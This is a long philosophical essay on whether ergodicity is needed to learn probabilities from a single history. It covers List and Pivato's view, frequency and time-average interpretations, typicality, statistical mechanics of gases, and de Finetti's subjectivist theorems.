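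Conservation of energy, one of the best-tested laws in physics, can also make a system non-ergodic. If an isolated gas could have had various energies, "the total energy is at most 5 joules" is persistent because energy is conserved, and it may well have a probability between 0 and 1. List and Pivato recognise this, and point out that any such system splits into ergodic components and that an observer who is part of the system is already confined to one of them.

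With this reply, the observer can still learn from her history, but what she is trying to learn has changed. If she wants only the probabilities within her own component, almost every history of any stationary system is enough, and the whole system need not be ergodic. If she wants the probabilities across all components, she does need the whole system to be ergodic, which is a demanding condition, but it isn't obvious why science should need those probabilities. It is therefore hard to interpret the view so that ergodicity of the whole system is both a demanding condition and one that science in general requires.

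An example in List and Pivato's appendix shows that even stationarity is sometimes unnecessary. A token starts at position 0 on an endless line and moves one place right or left on each toss of a fair coin. The chance of finding it at 0 is 1 at the start, 1/2 after two moves and 3/8 after four, so the system is not stationary and therefore not ergodic. But the token always moves right with probability 1/2, and an observer can learn this by counting its moves. List and Pivato use "partial symmetries", which preserve the probabilities of where the token goes next given where it is now, but not the unconditional probabilities of its position. One could also say that the sequence of moves is an ergodic system, although the sequence of positions is not. The observer still relies on ergodicity here, but only in a series she has extracted from the system.

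Landgrebe and Smith hold that no other formal concept explains as clearly as ergodicity why a model can fit past data and still predict badly. They argue that if a process is non-ergodic, the data a model will be used on come from a different distribution than the data it was fitted to. The bag is a counterexample. It is not ergodic, but the coin in the observer's hand behaves tomorrow exactly as it did yesterday, and she will do very well if she forecasts heads with probability 0.7. A coin that wears down does produce a changed distribution, but that is because the process isn't stationary.

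### The sense in which the condition is metaphysical

In their preprint, List and Pivato ask whether inference has "metaphysical prerequisites" and offer ergodicity as one. In the published paper, they write only "prerequisite". "Metaphysical" is still fair if it means that the condition concerns the system and its possible histories, regardless of what anyone knows or believes about them.

Suppose two people each toss a coin with a bias of 0.7 and get identical sequences forever. One drew her coin from the bag, while the other had the only coin there was. Only the second system is ergodic, but no toss that either person will ever see reflects the difference. The systems differ only in what would have happened if the first person had drawn the other coin from the bag.

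This view depends on treating the probabilities as objective chances. If they are instead an observer's degrees of belief, ergodicity is a feature of her opinions, and the same coin can be ergodic for one person and not for another. *Logical Structure of Physical Probability Assertions* makes the condition part of what a probability claim means. It holds that anyone who states a physical probability implicitly asserts that there is an underlying dynamics and that it is ergodic or has enough parts. On this account, a scientist who states a probability has already asserted ergodicity or a substitute for it, so she doesn't need it as a further premise, but her statement is false if neither holds.

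### Must the observer know that the system is ergodic?

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that nature is uniform. We cannot prove this assumption by reason, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change, or by experience, because any argument from experience already relies on it.

Ergodicity resembles Hume's principle, but stationarity is closer to it, since it requires the same probabilities tomorrow as today. Ergodicity adds the assumption that the actual history is typical of the other possible histories. Someone who expects bread to nourish her tomorrow because it always has does not need this assumption, because her expectation is only about the actual history. In one respect ergodicity is weaker than "uniformity" might suggest, because it allows the next thousand days to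 look quite unlike the last thousand. It is also far more definite than the idea that the future will "resemble" the past, since the ergodic theorem specifies which averages converge and to what.

Reliabilist replies to Hume hold that a person can gain knowledge by a reliable method even if she cannot prove that it is reliable. On this view, the system only has to *be* ergodic, because the frequencies will then converge to the probabilities whether or not the observer knows about ergodicity. This fits List and Pivato's description of ergodicity as a property that a system may or may not have. It fits less well with their statement in the preprint that scientists "rely on the hypothesis" that the system is ergodic, which suggests an assumption that scientists make and might have to defend.

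The reliabilist reply is right that counting converges on the probability when a system is ergodic, but convergence in the limit is not enough to make counting reliable for anyone with a finite record. Suppose a machine tosses either the 0.3 coin or the 0.7 coin, starting with each equally often, and after each toss has one chance in a billion of switching to the other. This system is ergodic and the probability of heads is 0.5, but nearly everyone who counts ten thousand tosses will report a probability close to 0.3 or 0.7.

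A scientist can also have the right number without being entitled to rely on it. If she publishes 0.7 as the probability for the whole system and a colleague asks about other coins, "it is correct if the system is ergodic" is a weak answer. It seems that the system only needs to be ergodic for her estimates to converge on all its probabilities, but she needs some reason to believe it is ergodic before she can claim to have learned them.

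### Occam's razor

List and Pivato offer Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, as a reason for believing in symmetries. The best-known form of the razor is that we shouldn't postulate more entities than an explanation needs. List and Pivato apply it to regularities instead, and say we should assume that the system has the largest set of symmetries consistent with everything we believe to be nomologically necessary. A world with many symmetries has a short description, so postulating more symmetries means postulating a simpler world.

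The rule does not always give a single answer. In List and Pivato's example, an observer of an endless grid of zeros and ones knows the values in six cells. The values are consistent with a grid that looks the same after any sideways shift, and with one that looks the same after any vertical shift, but not with a grid that has both properties. List and Pivato choose between the two hypotheses by asking which needs less evidence and commits the observer to less. They prefer the vertical hypothesis because it needs only three of the known values to yield its conclusions and fills in three columns, while the sideways hypothesis needs five and fills in five rows.

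The rule also requires the observer to know which of her observations reflect necessities. If she saw heads and then tails, and treated this as a necessary fact about tosses 1 and 2, she would have to reject time symmetry. List and Pivato therefore advise her to exclude only histories that she is confident are impossible. But someone who has seen only one history has little evidence about what could not have happened, and symmetries were meant to help with that problem.

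Even if these problems can be fixed and the razor supports time symmetry, that gives only stationarity, and a stationary system need not be ergodic. List and Pivato do not address this gap in the 2015 preprint. They use the razor to postulate symmetries, then conclude that one may estimate probabilities from frequencies by a suitable version of the ergodic theorem. The corresponding section of the published paper omits this step.

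Their form of the razor may even point the wrong way. An observer has recorded 70 per cent heads and is choosing between two hypotheses, a single 0.7 coin and a bag from which a 0.3 coin or a 0.7 coin was equally likely to come. Both have time symmetry, but only the bag is also symmetric between heads and tails. The consistency test looks at which histories are possible, and a record of 70 per cent heads makes no sequence impossible, so the test allows the additional symmetry. A rule that asks for as many symmetries as possible therefore favours the bag, which is not ergodic under time shifts. (Read literally, the rule would admit every transformation of the sequences whatever, so it surely needs some restriction that takes account of probabilities.)

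The familiar form of Occam's razor works better. Under it, we should not postulate a second coin that plays no part in explaining the tosses, so we should favour the single coin, which is ergodic. This is a reasonable working policy, but it does not show that there was no second coin. An observer who adopts it for simplicity still has no evidence about the histories that never happened.

### A dappled world

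Nancy Cartwright argued in *The Dappled World* (1999) that the laws of nature form a patchwork, each holding in its own domain, with no guarantee that any of them holds everywhere. List and Pivato concede that in such a world we presumably could not presuppose the symmetries, and our ability to generalise would suffer. One can also use Cartwright's point to object that scientists already make successful generalisations that hold only in shielded laboratories, for certain organisms, or under certain institutions. If they can do that without knowing whether the world is uniform overall, then symmetry of the whole world is not a precondition of science.

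One of the two replies in the paper's appendices is to study a simpler description of the system, which may have symmetries or ergodicity that the full system lacks. List and Pivato suggest replacing an atom-by-atom account of the solar system with three point masses for the Earth, Moon and Sun. They describe this model as two independently turning wheels and a typical ergodic system. But it is ergodic only if the ratio of the two periods is irrational and the orbits have the same sizes in every possible history. A rational ratio fails for the same reason that rotating a circle by a quarter turn is not ergodic. If a larger orbit had some chance of occurring, its size would be another persistent fact that one history could not average out.

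Their other reply is to use only local symmetries, which map one small region of space and time to another but don't apply to the whole. On a line of 10 places observed at 100 times, a shift would push some points off the edge, but one can still require the same rule to hold in every small block of the interior. This fits Cartwright's picture much better, and it is enough for testing laws within a patch. But it doesn't give List and Pivato what they need for probabilities, because the ergodic theorem concerns averages over regions that grow without limit, and the patch in this example has only 1,000 points.

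## The view that probability is the share of time a system spends in a state

List and Pivato treat a system's probabilities and its long-run frequencies as two different things, and they need ergodicity to connect them. If the two are the same thing, there is nothing to connect. Boltzmann worked with this idea in 1868, and the philosopher Jan von Plato defended it in papers of 1988 and 1989. As van Lith (2001) explains in *Ergodic Theory, Interpretations of Probability and the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, the probability of a set of states A is then, by definition,

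P_x(A) = lim (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ 1_A(x(s)) ds as t → ∞.

Here x is the system's starting state, x(s) is its state at time s, and 1_A is 1 when that state lies in A and 0 otherwise. The integral is the total time the system spends in A up to time t, so the formula gives the share of all time that it spends there. If most of a gas's molecules are in the left half of the container for a millionth of all time, that arrangement has a probability of one in a million.

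Under this definition, the observer who drew the 0.7 coin from the bag has a 0.7 probability of heads, because that is the frequency of heads in her history. The 0.5 from before the draw is not a share of time in either history. The drawback is that probabilities depend on the history, as the subscript x indicates, so the person who drew the other coin has different ones.

Von Plato holds that ergodicity provides "a characterization of cases where probability as time average" makes sense. He concludes that frequency probability in general applies only to ergodic systems.

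### Von Mises and random selection

This position is more liberal than that of Richard von Mises, who founded the modern frequency theory. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, von Mises limits the theory to "mass phenomena and repetitive events", such as games of chance. He held that a sequence of outcomes has probabilities only if its frequencies settle down, and settle to the same values in any subsequence chosen without looking at the outcomes being selected.

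The second condition excludes most systems in which today affects tomorrow. In the crude weather model, 40 per cent of all days are wet, but 70 per cent of days that follow a wet day are wet, so picking out those days changes the frequency. In the strictly alternating sequence, picking every other toss changes the frequency from 1/2 to 0 or 1. Van Lith reports that von Mises explicitly denied that the evolution of a single system could satisfy the condition. Von Plato drops the condition and keeps the frequencies.

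Neither theory gives a probability to a single event. Von Mises, quoted in *Reviving Frequentism* (Hubert, 2020), gives "the probability of winning a battle" as an example of a phrase that has no place in his theory. A 30 per cent chance of recession next year would have no place in it either. The time average is the share of years with a recession, and next year is a single year. Hans Reichenbach, another frequentist, allowed people to transfer a frequency to a single case but called the result a "fictitious" probability. The result also depends on which frequency they transfer, since the share of rainy days among all days differs from the share among days after low pressure.

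### Reichenbach's rule

An observer who defines probability as a limiting frequency still needs a way to find the limit. Reichenbach proposed that if m of the first n cases have had some feature, she should infer that the limiting frequency is m/n. Philosophers call this the straight rule. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, she should infer 0.7 and revise the figure as more tosses come in.

Reichenbach defended the inference on the pragmatic ground that someone has nothing to lose by using the rule. He did not try to prove that the inference is usually correct. If the frequency has a limit, someone who keeps applying the rule will eventually come within any given margin of it and stay there, because this is what having a limit means. If it has no limit, there is no probability for any method to find.

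The same defence works for countless other rules. Suppose someone always infers m/n + 100/n. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses she infers 0.8, and after 700,000 heads in a million she infers 0.7001. Her estimates have the same limit as the straight rule's, so her rule succeeds in the long run whenever the straight rule does. Reichenbach preferred the straight rule because it is simpler, but simplicity is no reason to think it more accurate after 1,000 tosses.

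Ergodic theory can strengthen part of Reichenbach's argument. He left open whether a limit exists, but Birkhoff's theorem guarantees one with probability 1 in any stationary system, even if the system isn't ergodic.

### What ergodicity can repair

Van Lith raises four difficulties for von Plato's definition, concerning independence, the existence of the limit, the starting state and change over time.

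Frequentists usually count independent repetitions, but in a deterministic system each state fixes the next. Von Plato answers that an ergodic system gives "asymptotically representative sampling" of its states. This is weaker than independence, which van Lith finds only in *Bernoulli* systems, the most random class in a hierarchy that has ergodicity as its lowest level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a Bernoulli system is the baker's transformation. A baker rolls a square of dough to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left. Suppose we follow one speck of flour and note at each step whether it is in the left or right half. We can write its horizontal position in binary as 0.a₁a₂a₃…. The speck is on the left when the first digit is 0 and on the right when it is 1, and each step deletes that digit. For a speck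 placed at random, the digits behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, so the record of lefts and rights does too, even though the starting position determines the whole record.

The independence holds only for a suitable division of the dough. If we record quarters instead of halves, a speck in the second quarter always moves to the right half at the next step. So ergodicity does not guarantee independence, but von Plato does not seem to need that guarantee. Birkhoff's theorem does not assume independence, and the share of wet days is definite even though wet days cluster. Independence matters mainly to someone who agrees with von Mises that randomness is part of what "probability" means.

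The limit in the definition may also fail to exist, as in the coin sequence whose runs keep doubling in length. Van Lith answers this with Birkhoff's theorem, which implies that such histories are negligible. This answer again depends on stationarity, which the theorem assumes.

If a system is ergodic, the share of time it spends in a state doesn't depend on where it starts, except for a set of starting states with probability 0. This is why the starting position matters for the point that moves round a circle by quarter turns but not for the one that moves by irrational steps.

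Ergodic theory does not help with probabilities that change. The coin that wears down, so that its chance of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.6, has a long-run frequency of heads of 0.6. By the definition, its probability of heads is therefore 0.6 even on the first toss, since no finite stretch of tosses affects the limit. The same problem arises when physicists open a partition and let a gas spread through a container. They want probabilities that change as the gas spreads, but shares of all time cannot change. Von Plato replies that nobody has to use one interpretation of probability everywhere. Van Lith agrees, but she thinks it would be very strange to need two interpretations within statistical mechanics, and for this reason she considers the time-average interpretation untenable.

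That verdict may be a little too harsh. In the weather model, the probability of a wet day three days after a wet day is 0.475. This is a ratio of two time averages, the share of days that are wet and have a wet day three days later divided by the share of wet days. Such ratios can describe any change that happens repeatedly. Even a sealed gas will, after an extremely long wait, almost always return close to its initial state, so "one second after the molecules were all on the left" picks out many moments in its history. But the method fails for a coin that wears out once or a universe that starts once from a special state, and these are the cases where an observer most needs to learn from a single history.

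### Time averages within a component

David Lavis accepts that time averages can depend on the starting state. In his version, a probability is the time average within the ergodic component that contains the system's actual state, so the system as a whole need not be ergodic.

His best-known example is a toy model called the Kac ring. Twenty balls, each black or white, are evenly spaced around a ring, and some of the gaps between them are marked. At each step every ball moves one place clockwise, and it changes colour if it crosses a mark. After 40 steps each ball has crossed every mark twice and has its original colour back. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible arrangements of colours, and no history includes more than 40 of them. If all arrangements are equally probable, the ring is stationary but has at least 26,215 separate components, so it is far from ergodic.

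Yet in most of these components the ring behaves much like a gas, and spends most of its time with fairly even numbers of black and white balls. Only about 1.2 per cent of all arrangements are lopsided, with four or fewer balls of one colour. The share of time spent in lopsided arrangements, averaged over components in proportion to their size, must equal that same 1.2 per cent. So the components in which the ring is lopsided more than a tenth of the time can contain at most 12 per cent of all arrangements. With more balls, this limit becomes tiny.

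In *When Does a Boltzmannian Equilibrium Exist?*, Werndl and Frigg define a gas's equilibrium in a related way, by the long-run fraction of time the gas spends in a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they use the fact that every stationary system divides into ergodic components to show that a non-ergodic system can also spend most of its time in equilibrium.

Lavis's version seems better for an observer with a single history. She will only ever see her own component, so its time averages are the ones she can count. But this version gives her no probability of having been in a different component. For example, "the coin is the 0.7 one" is true for her whole history, so its time average is 1, and no share of time corresponds to the chance that she would draw that coin.

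### Exceptional histories

Birkhoff's theorem allows exceptions, provided that they have total probability 0, and the baker's dough has many. For example, a speck that starts one-seventh of the way across has the binary position 0.001001001…, so it spends two-thirds of its time in the left half. Every starting position that is a ratio of whole numbers eventually leads to a repeating cycle, and every part of the dough, however small, contains such positions.

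On a strict reading of von Plato's definition, the speck at one-seventh causes no trouble. Its probability of being on the left is 2/3, because that is its share of time there, and anyone who applies the straight rule will discover this. But this probability differs from 1/2, the value a physicist would calculate from the area of the left half. The exceptional histories are therefore a problem for anyone who wants to connect the time average to such a calculation, or to be sure that the limit exists.

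The usual response is to ignore these exceptions because they have probability 0, but this looks circular. Van Lith objects that the ergodic theorem was supposed to show that area, or its counterpart for a gas, gives the right probabilities, which includes showing that a set with no area is improbable. Johnson (2005), in *The Logical Status of Physical Probability Assertions*, traces a similar charge against frequency theories to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. Frequentists say that a fair coin will land heads half the time. When someone objects that it could land heads every time, they answer that this has probability 0, which uses the word they were trying to define.

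The choice of measure matters here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a set can be small in measure but large by other standards, such as Baire category, a topological way of comparing infinite sets that doesn't use probability. By this standard, the set of starting positions for which the speck's frequencies converge to the expected values is small, and the set of exceptions is large.

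The encyclopedia's two replies are more practical. The first is that physicists ignore sets of measure zero everywhere, so the burden of proof may fall on those who object in this case. The second is that the success of statistical mechanics suggests that exceptional states are scarce. This second reply has some force for gases, because physicists have examined a great many of them, but much less for a universe or an economy, where the observer has only one history and would need to know whether it is an exception.

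David Malament and Sandy Zabell offered a more principled reply in 1980. They assume that there is an actual probability over the starting states of a gas in equilibrium, that it is stationary, and that it is continuous, meaning that moving a set of states by a tiny amount changes its probability only by a tiny amount. They prove that this continuity is equivalent to giving probability 0 to every set with no volume. In an ergodic system, the standard probability based on volume is the only stationary one that does this. Under these assumptions, the standard probability is the actual one, and the exceptions have probability 0.

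The continuity condition excludes, for example, a distribution that puts all the probability on the positions visited by a point moving round a circle by an irrational step. Shifting that set of positions slightly would reduce its probability from 1 to 0. It seems reasonable to exclude such a distribution if nobody can place the point with perfect precision, or if small disturbances constantly move it. Van Lith mentions both justifications.

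The argument faces two objections besides its restriction to ergodic systems. The first, from Stephen Leeds, is that an exactly stationary probability must always have been the same, so a gas that has just spread out from one half of its container could never have acquired such a probability. Van Lith therefore recommends requiring only that the averages of the relevant quantities stay within narrow bounds, but the uniqueness proof needs exact stationarity. The second objection applies only to the time-average view. Malament and Zabell start from a probability over starting states, and a system has only one starting state, so this probability is not a share of time. A follower of von Plato can use their argument only by admitting a second kind of probability. It is also unclear what imprecise placing or outside disturbance would mean for the whole universe.

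### Typicality

Hubert tries to avoid the circularity by starting from typicality, a cruder notion than probability. A behaviour is *typical* if almost all initial conditions produce it. This requires a measure that distinguishes sets containing nearly all initial conditions from sets containing nearly none, but it doesn't matter whether the measure assigns an intermediate set 1/2 or 3/4. Hubert then defines the probability of an outcome as the frequency it typically approaches over endless, uncorrelated repetitions of the process. A fair coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads because, in almost all possible universes containing such coins, about half of a long series of tosses land heads. The statistician John Kerrich's 10,000 tosses, of which 5,067 landed heads, are an example of this typical behaviour.

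Hubert's definition differs from von Plato's in an exceptional universe. If a coin there lands heads a third of the time forever, its probability of heads is 1/3 by von Plato's time-average definition but still 1/2 by Hubert's, because the typical frequency has not changed. An observer there who applies the straight rule will find 1/3 rather than 1/2.

Critics of typicality object that "almost all" is vague. Hubert accepts this but says that "tall" and "bald" are vague too, and people use them without trouble. The choice of measure is probably a bigger problem than the vagueness, because histories in which a third of the tosses land heads are almost none of the histories according to one measure and almost all of them according to another. Hubert answers that physics supplies the measure, which is the volume of sets of positions and momenta, or any other measure that gives size 0 to whatever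 has no volume. This is close to Malament and Zabell's condition and needs the same kind of justification.

What is typical may also differ from what is actual. Bruno de Finetti objected to von Mises that probability theory itself allows any frequency. Hubert thinks this was a good objection to von Mises, who could appeal only to observed outcomes. In Hubert's account, the laws and the initial state of the universe settle what a coin would do on later tosses. That gives the frequency a basis in fact, but the observer still has to assume that her universe is typical. This assumption is more modest than a full set of probabilities, which is an advance on the circular reply, but she cannot check it by counting.

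Hubert's definition also covers less than Birkhoff's theorem. It requires uncorrelated repetitions, so it suits coins tossed within a universe but not the weather, where one day affects the next.

### The evidence from gases

Gases are the obvious test case, since the ergodic hypothesis was about them and the standard method of averaging over all states of a given energy predicts their behaviour extremely well. The traditional explanation of why it works is that a measurement takes a long time compared with the motions of molecules, so it records a time average, which in an ergodic gas equals the ensemble average.

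Van Lith argues that the first step, which treats a measurement as an infinite time average, cannot be right in general. If every gauge showed an infinite time average, successive readings on one gas would always agree, and no gauge could record a fall in its pressure. An average over a finite time may also be far from the infinite one. The success of ensemble averages in the laboratory is therefore not direct evidence that probabilities are shares of time.

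For the second step, mathematicians have proved that some models are ergodic. The simplest serious model of a gas is a collection of hard balls that bounce off one another. The October 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry credits Nándor Simányi with the first general proof, in 2010, that this model is ergodic, well over a century after Boltzmann's hypothesis. The proof does not cover real molecules, which also attract and repel each other at a distance.

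Other models are not ergodic. The main general result about them is the KAM theorem, named after Kolmogorov, Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser. It concerns systems that would move in a perfectly regular way without some weak interaction. An example is a set of oscillators, each of which would keep its own energy forever if they did not interact. Under fairly general conditions, a sufficiently weak interaction only slightly distorts most of the regular trajectories. Each of these stays on its own surface, called a torus, and never reaches the rest of the states with the same total energy. Being on one of the surviving tori is a persistent event, and its probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 unless the tori fill the whole space. In either case the system is not ergodic. The theorem is less of a problem for large systems, because the known proofs require interactions that become extremely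 weak as the number of particles grows.

John Earman and Miklós Rédei argued in 1996 that ergodicity does not explain why statistical mechanics works. Statistical mechanics also works for some systems that are not ergodic, so something else must explain its success there, and that presumably explains its success for ergodic systems as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jean Bricmont's observation that the Kac ring and a set of non-interacting oscillators both show thermodynamic behaviour without being ergodic.

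Peter Vranas replied in 1998 that a system can be nearly ergodic, and that this is enough for most purposes. He calls a system ε-ergodic if it is ergodic on all of its states except for a region of very small probability ε. From any ordinary starting state outside that region, the share of time the system spends in a set of states differs from the set's probability by at most ε. If ε is 0.001, the system will spend between 29.9 and 30.1 per cent of its time in a set with probability 0.3. Roman Frigg and Charlotte Werndl defend the same idea in *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity* (2013). They argue that ε-ergodic gases behave as thermodynamics requires, and that there is evidence that the relevant systems are ε-ergodic.

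In 2025 the encyclopedia called Vranas's proposal promising but still listed three challenges to it. First, someone has to show that all the relevant systems are ε-ergodic. Second, Vranas developed the argument only for isolated systems with a fixed energy, and it is unclear how it extends to a gas that exchanges heat or particles with its surroundings. Third, the proposal represents equilibrium by a stationary probability, which makes the approach to equilibrium hard to describe.

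Near-ergodicity cannot fully answer Earman and Rédei, because the Kac ring is not nearly ergodic. With 20 balls, its largest component contains at most 40 of more than a million arrangements. Having a large number of balls seems to matter more there. Aleksandr Khinchin proved in 1943, without assuming ergodicity, that for quantities that are sums over single particles, the set of states whose time average differs noticeably from the ensemble average shrinks towards nothing as the number of particles grows. His proof does not allow the particles to interact, but later work has extended results of this kind to some systems with interacting particles.

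Lavis questions Earman and Rédei's assumption that one property must explain the success of statistical mechanics everywhere. Two gases may behave alike for different reasons, just as two patients may have fevers with different causes. If so, ergodicity can help explain that success for hard balls even though it plays no part in explaining it for the Kac ring.

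## The view that probability is degree of belief

An economist who puts the chance of a recession next year at 30 per cent may be reporting how strongly she expects one. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who objected to von Mises's theory, held that all probabilities are degrees of belief. His view allows probabilities for single events, which frequency theories exclude. If probabilities describe an observer's opinions, stationarity and ergodicity do too, and the observer may be able to learn from a history without first showing that the world is ergodic.

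De Finetti required only that a person's degrees of belief be *coherent*, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. The usual argument for this is that someone with incoherent beliefs should be willing to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who is 60 per cent confident of heads and 60 per cent confident of tails should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands tails. She would then lose 20 cents whichever way the coin landed.

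### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose someone is about to watch a long series of tosses and thinks that the order of the results makes no difference. She finds H, H, T exactly as probable as H, T, H or T, H, H, and likewise for longer sequences. De Finetti called such beliefs *exchangeable*. He proved that if her beliefs about an endless series of tosses are exchangeable, there is a distribution f over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that her probability for any particular sequence of n tosses with k heads is

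∫₀¹ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ f(p) dp.

Someone would arrive at the same formula if she believed that the coin had a fixed but unknown chance p of heads, that the tosses were independent, and that f described her uncertainty about p. De Finetti's observer judges only that the order of the tosses is irrelevant, and assumes nothing about chances. As van Lith puts it, she can act as if objective chances existed, and use all the mathematics that goes with them, without believing in any.

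For the bag with a 0.3 coin and a 0.7 coin, f is concentrated on those two values and the integral reduces to a sum:

½ × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7ⁿ⁻ᵏ + ½ × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The theorem requires an endless series. *Exchangeable Random Sequences* notes that exchangeable beliefs about a finite series need not be a mixture of independent draws, although they must in a sense be close to one. Suppose an urn holds one white and one black ball, and someone draws both. White-then-black and black-then-white each have probability 1/2, so order is irrelevant, but two whites are impossible. No mixture of independent draws gives this result, because the chance of two whites would be 0 only if white never came up. An observer of a finite series can therefore use the theorem only if she would keep treating the order as irrelevant however long the series became.

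### Learning which coin it is

The observer with the bag starts with even odds on the two coins. After each toss she multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the coins gave to the result, which is Bayes's rule. A head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a tail multiplies them by 3/7. After seven heads and three tails the odds are

(7/3)⁷ × (3/7)³ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6 to 1.

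Her probability that she holds the 0.7 coin is now 29.6/30.6, or about 0.967. Her forecast for the next toss is the average of the two biases, weighted by these probabilities:

0.967 × 0.7 + 0.033 × 0.3 ≈ 0.687.

If she sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are about 500 trillion to 1 and the forecast is practically 0.7.

For this observer, the 0.5 she began with and the 0.7 she ends with don't conflict, because each is her probability of heads given what she knew at the time. A frequentist has to decide which number is the real probability. List and Pivato's observer of the same bag cannot learn the 0.5, which the subjectivist had from the start.

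The initial weights matter for a while. An observer who at first gave the 0.7 coin a 10 per cent chance of being drawn would forecast 0.607 after the same ten tosses, while one who gave it 90 per cent would forecast 0.699. Their forecasts before the tosses were 0.34 and 0.66, so the data have already brought them much closer together.

People who know nothing about a coin would hardly limit themselves to two biases. Skyrms (2014), in *Grades of Inductive Skepticism*, goes back to the eighteenth-century solution of Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace, who spread the initial probability evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. With that starting point, every number of heads in n tosses is equally probable, and after h heads and t tails the probability of another head is

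(h + 1) / (h + t + 2).

Seven heads in ten tosses then give 8/12, or about 0.667. Reichenbach's straight rule gives 0.7, and the difference disappears as the number of tosses grows. The straight rule gives no measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Skyrms points out that if we take literally Reichenbach's advice to treat the observed frequency as the limit, someone who has seen six heads in ten tosses should bet her fortune against a penny that the limiting frequency is 0.6. Another toss would change the observed frequency, and she would then be just as sure of the new value.

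Laplace's result, that the observer's opinion converges on the true chance, holds for any initial distribution, even or uneven, that gives some probability to every interval of biases, however small the interval. Skyrms calls these distributions "skeptical priors" (a *prior* is the set of probabilities someone has before seeing the evidence), and his slogan is that they defeat scepticism.

Observers with narrower priors can fail badly without ever expecting to. In Skyrms's example, a dogmatist is certain that a coin's bias lies between 1/2 and 1, when it is really 1/4. He will never learn the true bias, but he is certain that he will, because he is certain that it lies in that range. The observer with the bag is in the same position if the coin she draws is a fair one that someone slipped in. Heads and tails will keep trading the lead, and each will eventually lead by any given number, so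 she will alternate forever between being almost sure that she has the 0.7 coin and almost sure that she has the 0.3 coin, an outcome to which she initially gave probability 0.

### The ergodic decomposition theorem

Exchangeability, which treats the order of outcomes as irrelevant, is a reasonable assumption for coin tosses but not for the weather. In the crude weather model, the sequence wet, wet, dry, dry has probability 0.067 and wet, dry, wet, dry has probability 0.007. Both contain two wet days, so exchangeability would require them to have the same probability, but the first is about nine times as likely.

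A forecaster can still think that the *date* makes no difference, in which case her beliefs are stationary. For stationary beliefs there is a more general theorem, which Valadier (2001), in *What Differentiates Stationary Stochastic Processes from Ergodic Ones*, traces to von Neumann's work of 1932. Every stationary probability is a mixture of ergodic ones:

Pr(E) = ∫ Q(E) dμ(Q) for every event E,

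where Q ranges over the ergodic probabilities and μ is a distribution over them. There is only one such μ for each stationary Pr.

The lecture notes *Decomposition of Stationary Processes into Ergodic Components* show where the ergodic probabilities come from. Take one history and record the long-run frequency of every event in it. With probability 1 these frequencies exist, and together they have all the properties of a probability, which we can call Q. It is stationary, because dropping the first step of a history does not alter a long-run frequency. It is also ergodic, because the frequency of a persistent event is always 1 or 0. Histories that share the same Q form one ergodic component, and μ gives each component the total probability of the histories in it. (The full proof needs some care, because there may be uncountably many events to check.)

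If the observer gives a persistent event a probability between 0 and 1, such as 1/2 for "the frequency of heads tends to 0.7", she is expressing doubt about which component she is in. Ordinary evidence can remove that doubt. Any two different ergodic probabilities imply different long-run frequencies for some event, so, as the blog post *On an Example of Vienneau's* (2010) explains, each gives probability 1 to a set of histories to which the other gives probability 0. If the number of components is finite or countably infinite, the lecture notes prove that some method of guessing from the first t observations will, with probability 1, settle on the right component.

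Von Plato took up the theorem in *The significance of the ergodic decomposition of stationary measures* (1982). De Finetti's theorem is a special case of the decomposition, because exchangeable beliefs are a special case of stationary ones and independent tosses with a fixed bias are a special case of an ergodic system. In van Lith's account, the general theorem allows a subjectivist to do for gases or the weather what de Finetti did for coins. Each Q consists of long-run frequencies, which are facts about a history. The observer's probability for rain is then the average of the frequencies she thinks possible, weighted by how probable she finds each, and it doesn't involve an objective chance of rain.

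Skyrms reaches a similar position by a slightly different route, in which the observer decides what counts as repeating an experiment. A transformation, such as the time shift, represents her decision. If her beliefs are unchanged by the transformation, she must be certain that every event has a limiting frequency, and her probability for the event must equal her expected value of that frequency. If her beliefs are also ergodic, she must be certain that the frequency will equal her probability. These commitments follow from Birkhoff's theorem, but the theorem does not guarantee that actual frequencies will behave as she expects. This removes most of the difficulty with exceptional histories, because the subjectivist claims only that the observer herself gives them probability 0.

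For List and Pivato, ergodicity makes learning possible, whereas for the subjectivist, an observer with ergodic beliefs has nothing left to learn about long-run frequencies. If she is certain that a coin is fair and its tosses independent, a thousand heads in a row will not change her forecast for the next toss. She can learn the coin's bias only if her beliefs are *not* ergodic. The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads can be an ergodic system even though her beliefs about it are not ergodic. As long as she is unsure of its bias, her beliefs must be a mixture over the possible biases.

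### Where the weights come from

De Finetti thought that the biases in his formula were fictions and that only the observer's overall probabilities were real. In *Probabilistic Causality, Randomization and Mixtures*, von Plato (1986) argues that the biases are real, because they are limiting frequencies, and that the weights may be fictitious. He compares three set-ups using urns, though coins would work equally well.

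Half the coins in a bag have a 0.3 probability of landing heads, and the other half have a 0.7 probability. If someone returns the coin and draws again before every toss, the tosses are independent and the frequency of heads tends to 0.5, so she can learn the average over the whole bag from one history. If she draws once and keeps the coin, she can learn only that coin's bias. In a third case, there is no bag, only one coin whose bias she thinks is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. She makes the same forecasts at every stage as if she had drawn the coin once from the bag, but her weights of 1/2 do not correspond to any draw.

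The universe and the climate seem to resemble the single coin, since nobody knows of anything like a bag from which they were drawn. This favours the subjectivist. If the weights express the observer's uncertainty, she can use them whether or not anything was ever drawn, and it would be a mistake to look for their true values. Someone who thinks the weights are objective chances has to explain what they are chances of.

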